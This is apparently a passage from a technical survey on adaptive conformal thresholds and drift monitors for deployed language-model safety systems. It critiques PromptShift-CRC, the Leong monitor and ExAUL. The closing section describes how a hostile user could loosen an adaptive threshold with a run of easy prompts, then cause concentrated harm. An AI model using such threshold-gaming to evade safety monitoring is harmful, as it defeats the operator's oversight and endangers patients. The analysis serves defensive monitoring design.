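The standard method is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The target level, alpha, stays fixed, but a second number, the working level, moves. For each new case, the system sets the threshold at the (1 − working level) quantile of earlier risk scores, often the most recent ones. Once someone has labelled the case, the working level changes:

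new level = old level + gamma × (alpha − violation).

Here "violation" is 1 if the risk score exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, and gamma is the step size. With alpha = 0.1 and gamma = 0.02, the level falls by 0.018 after a violation and rises by 0.002 after any other case. One violation offsets nine cases without one, so the level is steady only when one case in ten is a violation. If violations become more common, the level might fall from 0.10 to 0.05, which raises the threshold from the 0.9 to the 0.95 quantile.

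The long-run guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping:

1. Over *T* cases, the level changes by gamma × (alpha × *T* − number of violations).
2. The level cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the threshold is infinite, so no case can be a violation and the level rises. Above 1, every case is a violation and the level falls.
3. A level that starts at 0.1 therefore stays between −0.02 and 1.02. The number of violations can exceed 10 per cent of the cases by at most 0.12/0.02 = 6, or fall short of it by at most 0.92/0.02 = 46.

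The violation rate after *T* cases is therefore within 46/*T* of the target, which is 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 cases and about half a point after 10,000. This bound holds for any model, any prompts and any kind of shift.

### Bad stretches

The guarantee covers the average violation rate since the start, and the rate over a shorter period can be much higher. By the first step above, the number of excess violations in any stretch equals the fall in the level divided by gamma. If 20 per cent of 120 cases are violations, there are 24, which is 12 more than the 10 per cent target allows. Opoku and Banahene point out that the level only has to fall by 0.24 for this to happen, with gamma at 0.02.

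The level cannot fall that far from 0.1, so it must first have risen to about 0.22. Sixty cases in a row without a violation would raise it that far. If the hospital's assistant receives only easy questions over a weekend, the threshold will be too loose when the hard ones arrive on Monday.

The operator can reduce this problem by capping the level. With a cap of 0.15, the level can never fall by more than 0.17, so 120 cases can contain at most 20 violations. The cap doesn't change the limit of six excess violations, but it may make the system more cautious than necessary. A lower limit above zero is a mistake, because once the level reaches it, further violations no longer make the threshold more cautious, and the violation rate can stay above the target indefinitely.

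A rule can also achieve the right average violation rate without using any data. For example, setting the threshold at 1 for nine cases and at 0 for the tenth would give a rate of about 10 per cent. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, discuss a related criticism from other researchers that adaptive conformal inference may alternate between levels that are too high and too low, and reach its target only because the errors cancel.

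### Choosing the step size

A large step size makes such swings worse, but a small one makes the system slow to react. If a shift raises the violation rate to 30 per cent, the level falls by an average of 0.2 × gamma per case. Falling from 0.10 to 0.02 then takes at least 20 cases if gamma is 0.02, and at least 80 if gamma is 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their 2021 tests on stock prices. The best step size depends on how fast the right level is changing, which the operator does not know in advance.

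*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists four later methods that address this problem, including dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), from the 2022 paper by Gibbs and Candès. DtACI runs several copies of the original method in parallel, each with its own step size. After each labelled case, it finds the highest working level that would have avoided a violation and penalizes each copy according to how far its own level was from that one. With alpha = 0.1, the penalty for a level that was too high is nine times the penalty for one that was too low by the same amount.

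DtACI then picks a copy at random, favouring those with low recent losses. Every copy keeps a small minimum weight, so one with a large step size can quickly become the most likely choice when the data change after a long stable period. An earlier method, AgACI, weights old and recent cases similarly, so it can be slow to react to a sudden change.

DtACI needs more detailed labels than the original update, which only requires a reviewer to record whether an output exceeded the threshold. DtACI also requires the actual risk score.

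### Two versions of PromptShift-CRC

Both methods ignore what the prompts are about. Opoku and Banahene's PromptShift-CRC gives more weight to earlier cases whose embeddings resemble those of recent prompts. It also measures how far recent prompts are from the weighted calibration data, and relies more on recent cases when this drift score is high. Finally, it updates the working level as adaptive conformal inference does.

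The first version of the paper, from June 2026, seemed to show that static calibration with a target coverage of 90 per cent collapses when the prompt topic, source domain or user intent changes.

| Name of the stream | Static threshold: coverage (per cent) | Updating only: coverage (per cent) | PromptShift-CRC: coverage (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA topic shift | 31.2 | 88.7 | 89.5 |
| Summarization shift | 31.8 | 88.5 | 89.3 |
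| Safety intent shift | 31.8 | 88.9 | 89.7 |

A program, not a language model, generated the embeddings and risk scores, with sudden changes and bursts of high risk built in. The 31 per cent coverage therefore reflects the program's settings and is not evidence about topics, summaries or user intent.

Four other streams in that version used public benchmarks, but Opoku and Banahene did not run a model on those either. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they calculated the risk from each question's category and form. For SummEval, they used human ratings of existing summaries and ordered the stream from more consistent summaries to less consistent ones, so the risk was certain to rise.

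In the revised paper, Opoku and Banahene draw no conclusion from those benchmark streams. They add the experiments with real outputs described earlier, on MMLU questions and toxic prompts, and compare the methods more fairly. Any rule can reduce violations by raising its threshold, but the system then has to intervene more often, so they run plain updating with five window lengths and compare each method with plain updating at the same average threshold.

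By this standard, the similarity weights and the drift score added little. On the synthetic streams, PromptShift-CRC's violation rate over the 150 prompts after each shift was between 0.55 points lower and 0.15 points higher than that of plain updating. In the main tests on real outputs, it was at most 0.1 points lower. DtACI, which uses no similarity weights, did as well or better in most settings. When the toxicity bands recurred in short blocks, DtACI's violation rate was about 0.6 points lower than that of plain updating, while PromptShift-CRC showed no improvement.

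When parts of the method were tested separately, updating the threshold reduced violations more than similarity weights did. On the synthetic streams, the violation rate after a shift was 80.2 per cent with a static threshold, 29.5 per cent with similarity weights alone, and 9.5 per cent with updating alone.

### Static and updated thresholds for toxicity

The toxicity experiment used real outputs and had a real change in the upper tail of risk. The table gives averages over 24 orderings of the four toxicity bands, with a target violation rate of 10 per cent. The system keeps resetting a rolling threshold using recent labelled cases, but does not change the working level.

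| Method | GPT-2: coverage (per cent) | GPT-2: violations after a shift (per cent) | GPT-2: violations in the worst stretch (per cent) | Qwen2.5-0.5B: coverage (per cent) | Qwen2.5-0.5B: violations after a shift (per cent) | Qwen2.5-0.5B: violations in the worst stretch (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 86.7 | 14.4 | 39.0 | 86.3 | 14.4 | 36.9 |
| Rolling | 90.1 | 11.4 | 29.7 | 90.1 | 11.2 | 28.4 |
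| Updating only | 90.0 | 9.5 | 20.8 | 90.0 | 9.2 | 20.8 |
| PromptShift-CRC | 90.0 | 9.5 | 20.4 | 90.0 | 9.2 | 20.3 |
| DtACI | 90.6 | 9.7 | 21.7 | 90.6 | 9.4 | 22.0 |

The rolling threshold restored average coverage using fresh labels alone. Updating the level as well helped mainly after shifts and in the worst stretches. The bad stretches that remained were mostly due to chance. When GPT-2's prompts arrived in random order, with no shift, the worst stretch under plain updating still had 19.2 per cent violations.

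Updating also corrected thresholds that were too high. When the most toxic prompts came first, the static threshold was so high that the decision rule intervened on every later prompt. With updating, it intervened on 7.5 per cent of them, and coverage was 90.0 per cent. On MMLU, however, the rule intervened on every question even with updating.

### Whether drift warns of violations

All these methods need a steady supply of labels, so an alarm that used only the prompts would be valuable. Opoku and Banahene had suggested using their drift score as a diagnostic, and in the revision they tested whether violations were more common when the score was high.

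| Stream | AUROC of drift for violations | Violation rate in the top tenth of drift, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU categories | 0.51 | 2.4 points higher |
| Toxicity, GPT-2 | 0.43 | 4.4 points lower |
| Toxicity, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.44 | 2.7 points lower |

On MMLU, the drift score was barely better than guessing. On the toxic prompts, high drift coincided with slightly fewer violations, so an alarm based on the score would have sounded at the wrong times. The score hardly changed when the prompts shifted. With GPT-2, it averaged 1.354 just before a change of toxicity band and 1.362 just after, even though violations were more common over the first 25 prompts after a change (12.1 per cent) than over the next 125 (9.0 per cent). The embeddings seem to have captured what the prompts were about much better than how toxic the continuations would be.

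The test was hard because it counted violations of thresholds that were already updating. Updating keeps the violation rate near 10 per cent, which leaves little to predict. Drift might better predict violations of a static threshold, but Opoku and Banahene now describe the drift score as a measure of how unfamiliar a prompt is rather than an alarm.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, reports a detection rate of 86.8 per cent for a monitor that tracks a safety classifier's scores instead of the prompts. The monitor compares the last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 5 per cent of the reference scores and 25 per cent of the recent ones are above 0.5, the statistic is at least 0.20. The alarm threshold comes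 from 50 streams without a shift.

Leong tested four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, on five kinds of shift. Each of the 800 runs began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from a different collection. A run counted as a detection if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change set off no alarm. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Every shifted stream eventually set off the alarm, so runs failed only because of false alarms.

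The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Most of the new prompts in Leong's streams were harmful, while the reference prompts were harmless, so even a perfect classifier would give the new prompts higher scores and set off the alarm. Leong states that the test measures whether the alarm detects a constructed change in scores, not whether it detects a loss in accuracy.

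A drift alarm can sound even when most of the texts are harmless. This happened by accident in one condition, which used long texts with a harmful passage inside. The test software cut each text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300, but the alarm still sounded in these runs. The alarm can also fail to sound during concept shift, which can leave the classifier's scores unchanged.

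The change in Leong's streams was also far larger than most that a hospital would see, because every prompt after the change came from the new collection. In a simulation where only some prompts changed, the monitor detected the change 80 per cent of the time only when at least 20 per cent of prompts were affected. A method that adds up small deviations over time reached the same detection rate when 4 per cent were affected, but it needed about 930 prompts. Neither result suggests that the monitor would detect a rise in harmful requests at the hospital from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

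Ordinary variety in prompts can cause false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent. An operator would need to set the alarm threshold using prompts as varied as those the system receives.

An alarm also does not supply the labels needed to correct a threshold. Leong's system reweighted its calibration data after each alarm, but for three of the four classifiers the old and new prompts were so easy to tell apart that every old example received the same minimum weight. These equal weights gave an effective sample size of 300 out of 300, which looks ideal even though the reweighting had done nothing. Reducing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised Llama Guard's coverage on one shift from 55.5 to 88.5 per cent. But the calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones all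 counted as harmful, so this was not covariate shift, which the reweighting method requires. After an alarm, the hospital would do better to label a random sample of recent cases.

### Late, missing and wrong labels

Updating thresholds during use requires quick and truthful feedback. In safety screening, as Leong notes, labels typically do not arrive in real time, and a periodic check may not find a problem for days or weeks.

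Suppose the hospital's assistant handles 500 prompts a day and reviewers label all of them overnight. A shift raises the violation rate to 30 per cent. The threshold stays fixed until the labels arrive, so the first day has 150 violations instead of 50. If the hospital then applies 500 updates with gamma = 0.02, the working level drops from 0.1 to −1.9. The threshold is now infinite, so the assistant sends every question to staff and no violations are possible. Each such day raises the level by 1.0, so it takes two days to return to 0.1.

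Updating once a day, based on that day's violation rate, avoids this overshoot. With gamma = 0.4, the level would fall by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, from 0.10 to 0.02. The first day's extra violations would still happen, because no update can prevent errors that occur before the first label arrives.

Reviewers who cannot label every case can label a random tenth and update the threshold only on those. The threshold then takes about ten times as many prompts to adapt. The sample has to be random because if reviewers choose the cases that look most suspicious, the recorded violation rate will be too high and the threshold will become too cautious.

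Wrong labels are harder to notice, because the method holds the recorded violation rate at the target, whatever the true rate is. If reviewers miss half of the violations, a recorded rate of 10 per cent means a true rate of 20 per cent. If they catch every violation but also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other cases, the true rate is only about 5 per cent, and the system is stricter than it needs to be.

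### Feedback only on answered questions

Patients can give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only to answers they see. When the assistant abstains, nobody finds out whether its answer would have been right, so a system that has become too strict may never receive the feedback needed to loosen its threshold.

Lee, Jung and Park (2025) address this in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*. For each question, their method, ExAUL, randomly draws one of 1,000 candidate confidence cut-offs, favouring those with low past losses. The losses are mostly the penalties described under selective prediction (0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and alpha for an abstention), plus a small extra penalty for abstaining. Because the draw is random, the method can still try a lower cut-off after a period of using high ones.

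ExAUL also uses each piece of feedback to evaluate several cut-offs. Suppose the assistant shows an answer with a confidence of 0.8 and the patient marks it as wrong. Every cut-off at or below 0.8 would have shown the same answer, so the method penalizes all of them. If the assistant abstains, the method can penalize every cut-off above the answer's confidence for abstaining, but there is no information about the lower ones.

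Lee and colleagues prove that the error rate among answered questions approaches the target or falls below it, as long as the system keeps answering a reasonable share of questions. However, their bound is loose for realistic numbers of questions. After 30,000 questions, it allows an error rate 7.5 percentage points above the target if the system answered everything, and about 14 points above it if the system answered half, with a 5 per cent chance that the rate is even higher.

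In their experiments it was usually much closer. They mixed TriviaQA with the harder Natural Questions, either throughout a stream of 60,000 questions or in two blocks with TriviaQA first. The target error rate was 10 per cent, and the table gives the error rate among answered questions.

| Model and order | 20 per cent Natural Questions | 40 per cent | 60 per cent | 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
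| GPT-5.4, mixed | 7.0 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.4, two blocks | 7.2 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed | 8.2 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two blocks | 8.4 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 12.4 |

The error rate was about 16 to 21 per cent on Natural Questions and 5 to 7 per cent on TriviaQA, whatever the mix. The overall rate therefore rose with the share of hard questions, much as it would with a fixed threshold. A method that adapted fully would have become stricter as that share grew, which would have lowered both rates. ExAUL seems to have adapted only slowly, even over 60,000 questions.

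The feedback in these streams came from a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, which agreed with human labels on 91.7 per cent of about 4,300 answers. The 8.3 per cent disagreement rate is almost as large as the target error rate, so the true error rates could differ noticeably from those in the table.

### Users who react to the threshold

People change their behaviour in response to a system's decisions. A patient may reword a question after the assistant declines it, and staff may learn which phrasing gets an answer. Prompts that depend on earlier decisions are not exchangeable with the calibration data, so the guarantee of split conformal prediction does not cover them. The long-run guarantee of adaptive conformal inference still holds, because it applies to any sequence of cases. ExAUL's guarantee also holds when users react to past decisions, provided they choose each question before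 the method draws its cut-off.

Lee and colleagues tested this with a language model that played a hostile user and could see the assistant's earlier decisions. The simulated user first asked only hard questions, and the assistant responded by abstaining more. It then mixed hard questions on which the assistant was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. Across 15,000 questions, ExAUL kept the error rate below its target of 20 per cent.

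That target still allows harm to be concentrated in a short period. Under adaptive conformal inference with gamma = 0.02, users could loosen the threshold by sending 60 easy prompts, and a period of concentrated harm could follow without breaking the long-run guarantee. The cap on the working level limits how far users could loosen the threshold.

Users also influence the labels. A patient who believes an answer that gives the wrong dose may press thumbs-up, and the system will record the answer as correct. The hospital would need a pharmacist to check a random sample of the answers that patients approved, as well as those they marked as wrong.
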